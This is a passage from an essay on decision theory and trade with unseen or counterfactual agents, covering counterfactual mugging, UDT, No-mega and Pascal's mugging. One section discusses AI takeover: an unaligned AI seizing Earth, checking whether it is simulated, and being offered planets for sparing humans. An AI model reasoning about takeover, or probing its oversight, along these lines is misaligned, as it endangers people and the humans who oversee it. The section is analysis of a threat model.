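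Trade in the logarithmic model ends once (1 − *p*)*r* falls to 1, because the other type's share is then a single unit, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. This happens when belief in the other type falls to 1% with a hundred units of resources, or to one in a billion with a billion units. Treutlein's text states a different cut-off, but this one follows from his formulas.

Both models have diminishing returns, but the gains shrink at very different rates. How much a low probability should reduce your gift therefore depends on what a small gift would achieve, which is hard to judge for an agent you know nothing about.

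### Why disagreement reduces trade

A rare type can still gain substantially from trade if everyone agrees that it is rare. Treutlein considers a case with square-root returns in which all players believe that three quarters of the others are of a common type and one quarter are of a rare type. Under his compromise, every player spends about 85% of their resources on the common type's goals and 15% on the rare type's. Compared with each player pursuing only their own goals, the common type gains about 23% and the rare type about 55%. If each type instead believes that three quarters of the others are of its own type, each gains only about 5%.

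When everyone agrees on which type is common, members of the rare type expect to meet many members of the common type, so a small concession from each adds up. When each type thinks it is the common one, it sees trade as a large sacrifice for a few strangers who can offer little in return. Treutlein concludes that different beliefs can hinder trade.

These differences in belief don't require different priors, because agents of each type may take their own type as evidence that it is common. Treutlein assumes a common prior, so all players start from the same probabilities, and their beliefs differ only because of what they have learned since. You can then work out what a player of another type believes by asking what you would believe in its place.

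Without a common prior, you have to guess the other agent's prior separately. You also have to guess what it believes about you, since how much it gives depends on how much it expects you to give. You can't check these guesses with an agent you never meet. Treutlein warns that dropping the common prior assumption could reduce the gains further or undermine the analysis altogether.

Economists often assume a common prior, but *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) describes a long dispute over this assumption. Savage allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence could have different degrees of confidence in the same claim. Aumann generally supports the assumption but grants that it doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. The paper's results require only that players agree about which events have negligible probability. Unseen counterparts may not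 meet even that requirement, because one agent might dismiss a possibility that another takes seriously.

Disagreement can also encourage trade. According to *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, differing priors have been proposed to explain why people trade as much as they do in financial markets. Two people who disagree about an event can both expect to win a bet on it. Likewise, if each type overestimated how common the other was, both would expect more from cooperating. Treutlein leaves this case aside because he thinks agents are more likely to overestimate how common their own type is.

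### Dividing the gains

Even agents who agree about every probability may disagree about how much each should give. Alice and Bob could choose gifts that make their expected gains equal, which is Armstrong's idea of a fair deal. Alice would then give about 0.29 and Bob about 0.56, and each would expect to gain about 0.07. But this rule assumes that Alice's and Bob's units of utility can be compared.

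The Nash bargaining solution avoids that comparison. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Doubling all of Bob's utility figures would double every product, so the choice would stay the same. Under this solution, Alice gives about 0.32 and Bob about 0.50, and their expected gains are 0.05 and 0.13.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a version for players with private information, which weights each type's gain by its prior probability. An advantage is that the result doesn't change if you relabel one type as two identical ones. If we similarly weight Alice's and Bob's gains by their chances of existing, Alice gives about 0.28 and Bob about 0.58, and Alice now expects the larger gain, 0.08 to Bob's 0.06.

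All these deals are efficient, in the sense that neither agent could expect more without the other expecting less, but it is hard for both agents to choose the same one. If Bob gives 0.56 in the hope of equal gains, but Alice follows the "existing souls" rule and gives 0.2, Bob's expected gain almost disappears. Armstrong expects agents with different ideas of fairness to find it harder to reach a deal, so fewer would trade.

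Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. He also shows that the solution can be a dependency equilibrium, so agents who expect each other to follow it have no reason to choose differently. He prefers it to maximising the sum of everyone's utilities on a common scale, because that can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated.

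The Nash bargaining solution still needs a baseline for what happens without a deal. An obvious choice is the outcome when everyone pursues only their own values, but a deal may be unstable even if it gives everyone more than that. In Treutlein's example with three players, each gets 3 by acting alone. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Agents who can't communicate would have to guess both how to divide the gains and whom the others had decided to include.

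## Does a counterpart known not to exist give any reason to cooperate?

Suppose you know that the second room is empty, as you did after reading the note under the door. Then *q* is zero, and followers of CDT and EDT keep their unit, but the empty room can still affect what followers of UDT choose.

The standard test case is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tells you about an arrangement you had never heard of before. It has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 when asked after tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

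Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

Nesov's setup rules out two easy reasons to pay. You will never see Omega again, so you can't earn a reputation with it. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. So nobody in another branch collects the $10,000 because you paid. Only you could have gained, if the coin had landed heads.

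### Why the theories disagree

Under CDT you should refuse, because paying only causes you to lose $100. Under EDT you should also refuse. Your willingness to pay would have been good news before the toss, but you now know that the $10,000 isn't coming. Under UDT you should pay, because the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

UDT can recommend paying even when the coin is not fair. If the prior chance of heads is *p*, paying is the better policy when *p* × 10,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 100, or when *p* is above 1/101 (about 1%).

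CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time here, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out. Agents who follow either theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, but they would have committed to paying if they had heard about the game beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused.

A commenter on Nesov's post tries to make paying feel natural by supposing that the coin landed heads. Omega says that it would have given you $10,000 but foresaw that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person requires paying when the coin lands tails. Someone who refuses can accept this as advice for people still waiting for the toss, but it doesn't explain what you would gain by paying once the coin has landed tails.

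Another comment gives an everyday version. A lottery company comes to your street with its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Several people replied that you owe him $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. This differs from Omega's case because you have a friendship with your neighbour to protect, and he might have given you the winnings even if you would not have repaid him for a losing ticket.

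Counterfactual mugging also demands more than Newcomb's problem does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz already calls FDT's advice "insane" in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and where, according to FDT, you should still leave the thousand even though you can see the million. But people who would leave the thousand do at least find a million in front of them. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a forum post, distinguishes problems where choosing from an earlier standpoint makes you better off in your actual situation from problems where the gains go to other possible selves. Counterfactual mugging is of the second kind, and by the time you choose, you no longer believe that the self who gains exists.

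### What could persuade someone to pay?

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could persuade people who don't already follow UDT to pay, given that paying looks bad by their current standards.

You could commit in advance to act in each future problem as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. This covers counterfactual muggings that Omega sets up later, but not a problem you are "born into", where you had no earlier chance to commit. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating verdicts about such problems as a matter of cooperating with your past self, which it regards as separate from decision theory. Paying Omega would then resemble keeping a promise, although in Nesov's case your past self never made one.

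You might instead care about the possible world where the coin landed heads. If you give that world a weight *w* relative to the actual one, you should pay when *w* × $10,000 is more than $100, which means caring about it more than 1% as much. If Omega had offered only $101, you would have to care about it more than 99% as much. But nobody has shown that a rational agent must have this preference.

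Omega might make its forecast by simulating you. After heads, it would run a copy of you, tell the copy that the coin had landed tails, and watch what the copy did. You can't be sure that you aren't the copy. If you think there is a one-half chance that you are, and you care about the real person's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. This is the same value as before, but now calculated with your posterior. A follower of CDT could accept this calculation, because the copy's payment would cause Omega to hand over the money. However, Omega would have to lie to the copy about the coin, and Nesov's Omega never lies. A predictor might also be able to forecast your choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether they were real.

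### Insurance that comes too late

Armstrong accepts much of the argument from commitment. An agent that follows CDT would rewrite itself to do better in future problems of this kind, because it expects to profit. If you first hear of the mugging when Omega announces tails, you have missed the chance to do this. Armstrong compares this to a mugging that depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. You could bind yourself to pay during the moment when you may be unsure, but doing the multiplication would be more sensible.

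No agent can make a commitment before it exists. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob comes into existence, and whoever exists can give up one unit of their own goals to produce three units of the other's. If they could have agreed before the toss that whoever existed would do this, each would have expected to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or one unit. But if Alice is the one who exists, she loses a unit by honouring the bargain, and Bob will never exist to do anything for her. The bargain is not profitable for her at any point in her life. Armstrong describes this as insurance against never having existed that is offered too late to be worth buying.

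He allows some exceptions. Someone might have simulated Alice and Bob before either existed so that they could negotiate. The simulated Alice would gain by agreeing, and the real Alice might too if she couldn't tell which one she was. A large network of agents might also enforce such bargains. If it would take two units from Alice for withholding one, she should hand over the one. He again makes an exception if other possible worlds are real and Alice cares about them. In each case, Alice has a reason to cooperate because some agent that isn't merely possible can affect what she cares about.

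A follower of UDT will reply that Armstrong measures profit from the wrong moment. Judged from the prior, the policy of honouring the bargain is worth one unit to Alice, so she should follow it for the same reason she should pay Omega.

This reply is weaker for Alice than for you in the mugging. Omega makes your $10,000 depend on your willingness to pay, but nobody makes Bob's conduct depend on Alice's, so she has to suppose that someone with radically different values would have honoured the bargain because she does. Her policy gains 0.5 × 3 × *d* and loses 0.5, so it is worth following only if *d* is above one third.

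Alice also has trouble finding the right prior. Yesterday you could have sincerely given Omega's coin an even chance of heads, but Alice was never unsure whether she would exist. If UDT requires her to use the probabilities she started with, she should refuse, because her own existence is already certain under them. To get the opposite verdict, she must adopt a prior she never held over all the agents that might have existed in her place.

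Armstrong's argument shows that an agent without such a prior will never profit by adopting one, so an agent that refuses has no reason to change, though the argument can't refute someone who already accepts such a prior. You can therefore commit to paying in every future mugging and still have no reason to cooperate with the person who might have been born instead of you.

### A game in which the payer always gains

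Two contributors to LessWrong independently devised a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
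| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of CDT who sees heads reasons that Omega has already predicted what she would do on tails, so she keeps the $100. She would reason the same way if she saw tails, so she gets nothing either way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever side comes up. So you can end up richer because of what you would have done in a situation that never arose, and a theory that always ignores this will cost you money.

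This doesn't settle the original mugging, in which no money is coming to you after tails. In the symmetric game, someone who pays after heads would almost certainly have paid after tails, since the face of the coin is irrelevant to the decision. Your payment is therefore evidence that you will receive $10,000. Followers of EDT and FDT can pay for the sake of that money, without caring about a self who doesn't exist.

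A defender of paying might try to break this link by having Omega ask for $200 after tails. Being willing to pay $100 after heads then no longer guarantees that you would pay $200 after tails, so you may have to treat these as separate decisions and compare whole policies. Always paying leaves you with $9,900 after heads or $9,800 after tails, both much better than nothing. But the new version can't settle the original, because it supports a policy that makes you better off in every case, whereas Nesov asks you to accept a loss in the actual case for the sake of a gain in a case you know didn't happen.

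### The middleman

Omega could use a digit of pi instead of a coin. If you haven't calculated the digit, you may treat it as equally likely to be odd or even, although it could never have been different. If it is odd, no agent could have correctly calculated that it is even.

A comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes how even an impossible agent might influence a bargain. In its example, agent *O* knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, agent *E* knows that it is even, and agent *U* doesn't know which it is. *O* has no reason to consider *E*, which can't exist. But *U* has to take *E* seriously, and *O* has to take *U* seriously because *U* exists.

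Suppose Omega asks for $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega gives $1,000 to an agent that it predicted would pay in the odd case. *E* would like *O* to pay, but *O* knows that *E* is impossible, so *E* has nothing to offer it. *E* can instead offer *U* $100 to act as a middleman. *U* then spends $2 on something *O* wants, provided that *O* pays Omega. The three agents exchange no messages, so each has to work out what the others would agree to.

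*O* comes out $1 ahead. *U* thinks there is an even chance that *E* exists, so it expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − $2, or $48. *E* would have gained $900. But the digit is odd, so *E* never pays and *U* loses its $2.

*O* pays here because a real agent makes paying worthwhile, and *U* bears the loss from backing an impossible agent. *O* therefore has a reason to pay only if some real agent is still unsure of the digit, controls something *O* wants, and can predict what *O* will do. *U* might be *O*'s earlier self, before it calculated the digit. The two would agree more easily because they share goals, but the earlier self no longer exists to reward anyone. *O* then faces the earlier question of whether it should honour a commitment it never made.

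What UDT recommends is also less clear when a mugging depends on a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi. *Two Types of Updatelessness* and the discussion below it consider a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. A follower of UDT is supposed to choose as if they didn't know the answer, but it is unclear how much of their other knowledge they should disregard. If they disregard too few of the primality tests they know, they will be confident of the answer and may refuse to pay, but if they disregard too many, they may no longer understand the problem well enough to choose sensibly.

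In an example from the same discussion, Omega says it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, and asks for $1 because it is not. Paying could be a good policy, absurd as it seems, if Omega picked its statements by a process that was as likely to produce true statements as false ones. If Omega searched for false statements, paying would lose you a dollar every time. So the right prior depends on how Omega came to ask the question as well as how hard it is.

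### Imagined partners and real ones

*Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) suggests that people may already bargain loosely with counterfactual agents. For example, you help a friend who can never repay you because you believe the friend would have helped you if your positions had been reversed. Such trades would produce roughly the rule that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. They might also explain why people feel they owe more to neighbours than to distant strangers, since neighbours can more easily imagine swapping places with each other. owencb doesn't claim that the rule came from such trades.

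The commenter Lumifer objected that nobody can trade with "a figment of one's own imagination". owencb replied that in a large enough multiverse the imagined person is real, and that your ability to picture them is some evidence that they exist. Alternatively, acting as though you were trading with an imagined person may be a simple rule that leads real people to treat one another better. Both replies give you a reason to help, but neither relies on a counterfactual agent. In the first, the counterpart exists but is unseen, and in the second, the rule is useful because other real people follow it too.

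Another commenter doubted that the imagined swap always makes sense, since an early nineteenth-century slave owner could hardly have changed places with the person he enslaved without both becoming quite different people. owencb accepted that such cases are harder to picture and thought people would trade less in them, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to base morality on this kind of trade.

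### Deals between worlds where AI alignment succeeds and fails

Whether the partners are real or imagined also matters for a proposal about artificial intelligence. AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want. If humans fail at it, a powerful AI might seize control of Earth and kill them while pursuing its own goals. If they succeed, they might settle much of the universe. The proposal is that they could then use some of the resources they gain to reward AIs for sparing humans where alignment failed.

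Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, develops a version of this idea and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In his version, humans who have succeeded run many simulations of civilisations about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If the AI takes over and binds itself never to harm the humans, its simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a server to run on.

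An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it spares the humans, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare them when it puts the chance of being simulated above 1/11, or about 9%. Even a follower of CDT could agree, because the argument only requires the AI to be unsure whether it is simulated, not to care about counterfactual agents.

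The humans' reason to take part is less obvious, since they give away planets after they have already succeeded. If the worlds where alignment failed are real, perhaps as other branches of a quantum multiverse, then giving away planets saves real people there. Matolcsi grants that this is a bad deal for someone who wants to maximize total value, because it gives up more than one planet for each one saved. He thinks many people would still accept it, because they don't want their friends and their friends' children to be killed.

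Now suppose there is only one world. If alignment succeeded in it, there is nobody to save, and the humans face a counterfactual mugging: they would have to give up planets because of what an AI would have done if alignment had failed. Humans who update on the success will keep their planets, and an AI that foresees this will expect no reward. But Armstrong's objection about insurance doesn't apply, because the humans exist before they know how alignment will turn out and can commit in time. Matolcsi does this by promising to put resources into such simulations if he lives to see alignment succeed, and he hopes that a future AI will read the promise.

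The number of worlds also affects what the AI should believe. Suppose alignment has a 1% chance of success, successful humans run 1,000 simulations, and each failure leads to one AI taking over a real Earth. If both kinds of world exist, with 99 failures for every success, there are 1,000 simulated AIs for every 99 real ones, so the AI should be about 91% sure that it is simulated. If there is only one world, the self-indication assumption still gives 91%. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only AIs that have taken over in the reference class, the probability that the AI is simulated stays at 1%. The AI would not spare the humans then, because a 1% chance of ten planets is worth less than a 99% chance of one.

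### Would the deal work?

Nate Soares, who proposed FDT with Yudkowsky, has raised several objections, which Matolcsi quotes and answers. Soares points out that someone who gives alignment a 20% chance of success need not think it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from the present, because the outcome may be almost settled. If success requires 75 separate strokes of luck, each with even odds, it happens in one branch out of 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Soares estimates that the survivors would struggle to secure a single star for everyone else, even if they traded away all their matter.

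Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He also sees no reason to count only branches that start now. The deal could include branches that split off two hundred years ago, or any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same proposal.

Soares's point about branches is weaker if the successful humans are merely possible, because the relevant figure is then the 20% that people assigned before they knew the outcome. But an AI that has deduced humans were bound to fail is like *O*, which knows that the digit of pi is odd. It would have to disregard what it knows, or find a middleman that doesn't know it yet. The humans would be relying on the AI to follow a form of UDT that nobody has managed to state clearly.

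Soares also doubts that the survivors would know what to offer, because failed projects might produce AIs with many different goals. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the simulators can observe what each simulated AI wants and reward it with that, so they don't have to guess what the real AI wants. This works as long as a real AI can't tell itself apart from the simulated ones. If it can recognise that it is an unlikely sort of AI for anyone to simulate, it should be more confident that it is real.

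The survivors may also have to offer more than one planet, because sparing humans could slow the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for rival civilisations, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than one part in a hundred million. An AI that adds up its resources across all worlds would require a larger offer if success were rare. If only one world in a hundred succeeded, the survivors would have to offer about a hundred times as much, or one millionth of everything they had. They could still offer that much, but at Soares's odds even everything they had would not be enough.

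Even an AI that accepted the deal might kill many people while taking over, if that made it more likely to win. And successful humans may not be the only possible simulators. Matolcsi thinks they are the most obvious candidates, but concedes that an AI that could think of many others, with different aims, might stop trying to please any of them.

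## What if opposite counterparts are equally possible, or no probability can be defended?

Whether you should pay Omega depends partly on who else you might have met. No-mega, the opposing counterpart introduced at the start, gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would refuse Omega's request for $100. Suppose that, before you have met either, you think Omega and No-mega are equally likely to exist.

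| | Probability | You would pay Omega | You would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Omega, coin lands heads** | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| **Omega, coin lands tails** | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| **No-mega** | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| **Average** | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Under UDT you should now refuse, although you should pay if Omega is the only possibility. If *p* is Omega's share of the combined probability of Omega and No-mega, a policy of paying is worth *p* × $4,950 and refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × $10,000. Paying is better when *p* is above 10,000/14,950, or about 67%. Omega has to be about twice as likely as No-mega because Omega gives you the $10,000 only if the coin lands heads, while No-mega gives it without a coin toss.

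Similarly, suppose the second of the two rooms may hold a judge of character who is never wrong. One kind of judge credits you with ten units if you are a person who pays, and another kind credits you with ten if you are a person who keeps the unit. If their probabilities are *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, paying is worth 10*q*<sub>1</sub> − 1 and keeping is worth 10*q*<sub>2</sub>, so you should pay only if *q*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *q*<sub>2</sub> by more than 0.1. If the probabilities are equal, the expected credits cancel out, but paying still loses you the unit, so you should keep it.

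### The many-gods objection

Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that you should believe in God even without good evidence. If God rewards believers with infinite happiness, any nonzero probability that God exists gives belief infinite expected utility, while disbelief has only finite expected utility. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way. The many-gods objection generalises his remark to other possible gods, who would reward other beliefs.

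Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018), distinguishes an ambitious form of the objection from a modest one. The ambitious form adds a god who saves only people who believe in no god. If this god has any positive probability, disbelief also has infinite expected utility, and the sceptic concludes that neither choice is better. Duncan thinks this fails because the probabilities must matter. If one lottery ticket for infinite happiness wins 999,999 times in a million and another wins once in a million, both have infinite expected utility, yet the first is obviously the better choice. He therefore replaces infinity with a finite number so large that worldly gains and losses become insignificant. The better choice is then whatever the more probable god rewards.

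In the modest form, the sceptic needs to show only that nobody is entitled to think Pascal's god more likely than the god who favours sceptics. Duncan defends this claim, though he accepts that the second god is extremely improbable and that no scripture mentions it. He doubts the New Testament's value as testimony because its accounts conflict and people who had not seen the events wrote them down decades later.

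Only the modest form can be used against Omega, because Omega's payments are finite. You should refuse only if No-mega is at least about half as likely as Omega, so pointing out that No-mega is possible isn't enough. But it is also hard to show that No-mega is less likely than that. Believers can at least point to scripture, but nobody has any testimony about unseen counterparts.

Even proof that a powerful agent exists would not show which choice it rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions the philosopher Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

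### Is No-mega a fair objection?

In Nesov's puzzle, Omega is the only such agent that matters, so bringing in No-mega arguably makes it a different puzzle. If such additions were allowed, you could reverse the verdict in any decision problem by inventing another predictor. One that gave $50,000 to everyone who would pay Omega would make paying the better policy again, and one that rewarded defectors would change the answer to the prisoner's dilemma. A participant in the forum discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* says that thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, and that if possible anti-muggers interfere with the test, you should change the experiment until they don't.

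That is fair when the aim is to compare theories, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to cooperate with an unseen counterpart, because nobody has stipulated which agents exist. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (abramdemski, 2024) notes that when people claim UDT solves a problem, they assume that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the answer. An agent that had to learn which problem it faces must have started with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds.

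The strange agents may cancel out. For any possible agent that does one thing if it predicts you would pay Omega and another if it predicts you would refuse, there is a possible agent with those responses swapped. If you have no reason to think either is more likely, the pair has no effect on your decision. Omega is an exception because its opposite would have to lie, describing the same deal to you and then rewarding refusal. Since Nesov specifies that Omega is honest, Omega is much more likely than its opposite, and you should pay.

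But this works only if the other pairs balance almost exactly. Some of them will also pair an honest agent with a liar, and if honesty makes Omega more likely, it should make those honest agents more likely too. Small imbalances matter when the payments are large. Suppose two opposite agents would each give away a trillion dollars, and each has a probability of about one in a million. If one is 1% more likely than the other, the difference is worth about $10,000, which is twice what a policy of paying Omega is worth.

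A simplicity prior gives a reason to favour Omega over No-mega. A description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer and add that No-mega rewards people who would refuse it. If each extra binary digit in the description halves the probability, 100 extra digits make No-mega about 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely than Omega. Two extra digits would be enough to justify paying, since Omega would then be four times as likely as No-mega.

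This argument is good against No-mega as described, but small changes to the example weaken it. Writing $10^1000 takes very few more digits than writing $10,000, so a promised reward can grow much faster than its probability falls.

An opposing counterpart also doesn't have to refer to Omega. abramdemski imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating on evidence for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. If your prior gave this world a probability of one half and the lizards offered more than Omega did, then under UDT you should refuse Omega on Earth. A reply in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* adds that the lizards might reward conduct in many worlds, and then describing them wouldn't require singling out Earth. But if the lizards can provide only a limited amount of utility, spreading it over many worlds leaves less at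 stake in this one.

### Why UDT cannot simply update

If Omega is standing in front of you, you have excellent evidence that Omega exists. Followers of EDT can use this evidence and stop worrying about No-mega. But they also use the evidence that the coin landed tails, so they still refuse to pay.

A follower of UDT can't so easily choose what to update on. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* argues that an agent that updates on meeting Omega has no clear reason not to update on the coin as well. If it updates on neither, it should follow whichever policy looked best under its original prior, which may have included No-mega.

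You could keep your knowledge of Omega while setting aside your knowledge of the coin. Paying then again has an expected value of $4,950. But in Nesov's story, you are never in this state of knowledge, because you learn about the deal and the coin together. Someone who prefers to refuse could just as well set aside both. To choose between these standpoints, you need a principle that separates facts you should act on from facts you should disregard, and UDT doesn't supply one.

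In ordinary cases, UDT does let evidence affect what you do. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a sign will offer you $5 for pressing a red button, and a 25% chance that it will offer you $5 for pressing a green one. The best policy is to press whichever colour the sign names. If you see the green sign, you press green, even though red still has the higher prior probability. Your response to the green sign makes no difference in the worlds where the sign is red, so you can ignore those worlds.

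No-mega removes this separation. In the world that contains No-mega, you never meet Omega, but your payment depends on what you would have done if you had. A follower of UDT who meets Omega must therefore still take No-mega into account. Whether to pay depends partly on how much prior probability to give to agents that reward or punish you for your response to Omega. One side thinks such agents are so complicated that Omega is far likelier, while the other doubts that anyone can justify such a comparison. The two sides can agree about what UDT recommends for each prior and still disagree about whether to pay.

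Agents that update have some of the same trouble. A commenter on abramdemski's post describes a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. No observation could rule out this god, so an agent that gave it a high enough prior would avoid apples all its life. The commenter thinks the remedy for every theory is to start with a reasonable prior. abramdemski replies that the problem is significantly worse under UDT. An updating agent can stop caring what lizards want once it sees that it isn't in Lizard World, but a UDT agent can still obey them even when it is certain that it is on Earth.

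### Tiny probabilities of huge benefits

The rule *q* × *d* × *b* > *c* sets no lower limit on *q*. Helping an ordinary counterpart with a *q* of 0.4, a *d* of 0.5 and a benefit of 10 units has an expected return of 2 units. Helping a remote one with the same *d*, a *q* of one in a trillion and a benefit of a quadrillion units has an expected return of 500. Under the rule, it is therefore worth giving up any amount below 500 units for an agent that almost certainly doesn't exist.

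There might also be an opposing counterpart that offers a quadrillion units to people who keep their money, with the same dependence on your choice. If its probability is 1.1 in a trillion, the two counterparts together give you a reason worth 50 units to keep your money, but if it is 0.9 in a trillion, they give you an equally strong reason to pay. It is hard to see how anyone could know which probability is right.

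This is a form of Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky raised in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. In the version that *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes, a mugger asks how likely you think he is to keep a promise. You say one in a quadrillion. He then asks for $20 today and promises you $100 quadrillion tomorrow. The promise has an expected value of $100, so you should hand over the money and expect to be $80 better off. He can repeat the offer every day.

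**Bounded utility.** One solution is to cap the value of any outcome. If the maximum is 20 billion units, a one in a quadrillion chance is never worth more than 0.00002 units, so you don't pay the mugger. In the two rooms, with a maximum of 1,000 and a cost of 1, you can ignore any counterpart for which *q* × *d* is below one in a thousand.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent would eventually reach its maximum utility, after which every further action would be equally worthless to it. If the maximum is very high, the mugger may still succeed, and if it is low, the agent soon has nothing left to gain. This objection is strongest against an abrupt limit. If utility instead approached its maximum more and more slowly without ever reaching it, every improvement would still add some utility. But an agent near the maximum would then give very little weight to enormous benefits,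 which is troubling if those benefits include other people's lives.

**Ignoring small probabilities.** An agent who treats every probability below some threshold as zero can be exploited. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a friend who ignores any chance of one in twenty or less. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny on 1 to 19 and taking a fortune from him on 20. He thinks he can't lose, so he plays repeatedly until he is ruined. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because you could make the same kind of offer using a die with more sides.

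The rule also depends on how finely you describe the possibilities. Each side of that die has a one in twenty chance, so your friend should think that it won't land on any of them. Likewise, suppose you ignore probabilities below one in a million and can think of a thousand kinds of counterpart, each with a probability of one in two million. You would ignore each kind on its own, but the chance that at least one exists is about one in 2,000, which you would not ignore.

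**Penalties that grow with the number affected.** The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a penalty for the case of a mugger who threatens to harm a vast number of people. Few people can ever affect 20 quadrillion others. If only one person in 20 quadrillion can, your chance of being that person is about one in 20 quadrillion. This probability falls as fast as the number of people threatened rises, so the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. Olum's penalty on large universes works in much the same way.

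The main drawback of the penalty is that you would have to be extremely pessimistic about ordinary projects with large effects. Billions or trillions of people may live in the coming centuries, and stopping global warming would affect all of them. You would have to start out thinking that humanity's chance of stopping it was perhaps one in hundreds of billions. The reasoning also fails if the universe contains infinitely many people, since everyone could then be in a position to affect 20 quadrillion others.

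Hanson's argument is also little help to the self-interested person in the two rooms. It depends on how rare it is to have power over many people, but an unseen counterpart might promise an enormous benefit to you alone. You could apply a similar penalty based on the size of the benefit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* favours reducing the probability in exact proportion to the reward. If the probability fell more slowly, the mugger could always succeed by promising more. If it fell faster, you might agree to 2,000 separate requests for a penny but refuse a single request for $20 with the same total reward. With an exactly proportional penalty, *q* × *b* is constant, so every promise is worth the same, whatever its size. This protects you from the mugger, but it would also lead you to ignore a larger benefit that really was on offer.

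### When you can defend no single number

All these calculations assume a definite probability for each counterpart, but you might think the evidence supports only a range. Suppose an occupant has a 60% chance of paying if you pay and a 10% chance if you keep, so *d* is 0.5 and the threshold for *q* is 0.2. You can't justify any particular *q*, but you are confident that it lies between 0.01 and 0.6.

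Imprecise probabilities represent this state of mind with a set of numbers. At a *q* of 0.01, paying leaves you 0.95 units worse off on average than keeping, and at 0.6 it leaves you 2 units better off. There are several rules for choosing when different numbers in the set make different choices better.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rule out an act only if another is better at every *q* in the range | Pay or keep |
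| Choose the act with the better worst case | Keep |
| Choose the act that could fall short of the other by less | Pay |
| Use the midpoint of the range, 0.305 | Pay |
| Use the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, about 0.08 | Keep |

The first rule, maximality, lets you avoid claiming more than you know, but it often leaves the choice open. It also ignores most of the information in the range. The case for paying would seem strong if *q* were between 0.19 and 0.99, and weak if *q* were between 0.01 and 0.21. Maximality permits both acts either way, because each range includes numbers on both sides of 0.2.

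A small improvement to one act doesn't settle the choice. If the organisers add half a unit for anyone who keeps, the threshold for paying rises to 0.3, which is still within the original range, so both acts remain permissible. If the two acts had been equally good, the bonus would have made keeping better. Under maximality, they are therefore incomparable rather than equally good.

If you are cautious about the worst case, you can use the second rule in the table and judge each act by its lowest expected utility. Both acts do worst when *q* is 0.01, where paying is worth −0.94 and keeping is worth 0.01, so you keep. Your choice then depends entirely on the most pessimistic value of *q* you are willing to consider. If you are instead cautious about missing an opportunity, you compare the 0.95 you might lose by paying with the 2 units you might forgo by keeping, and you pay.

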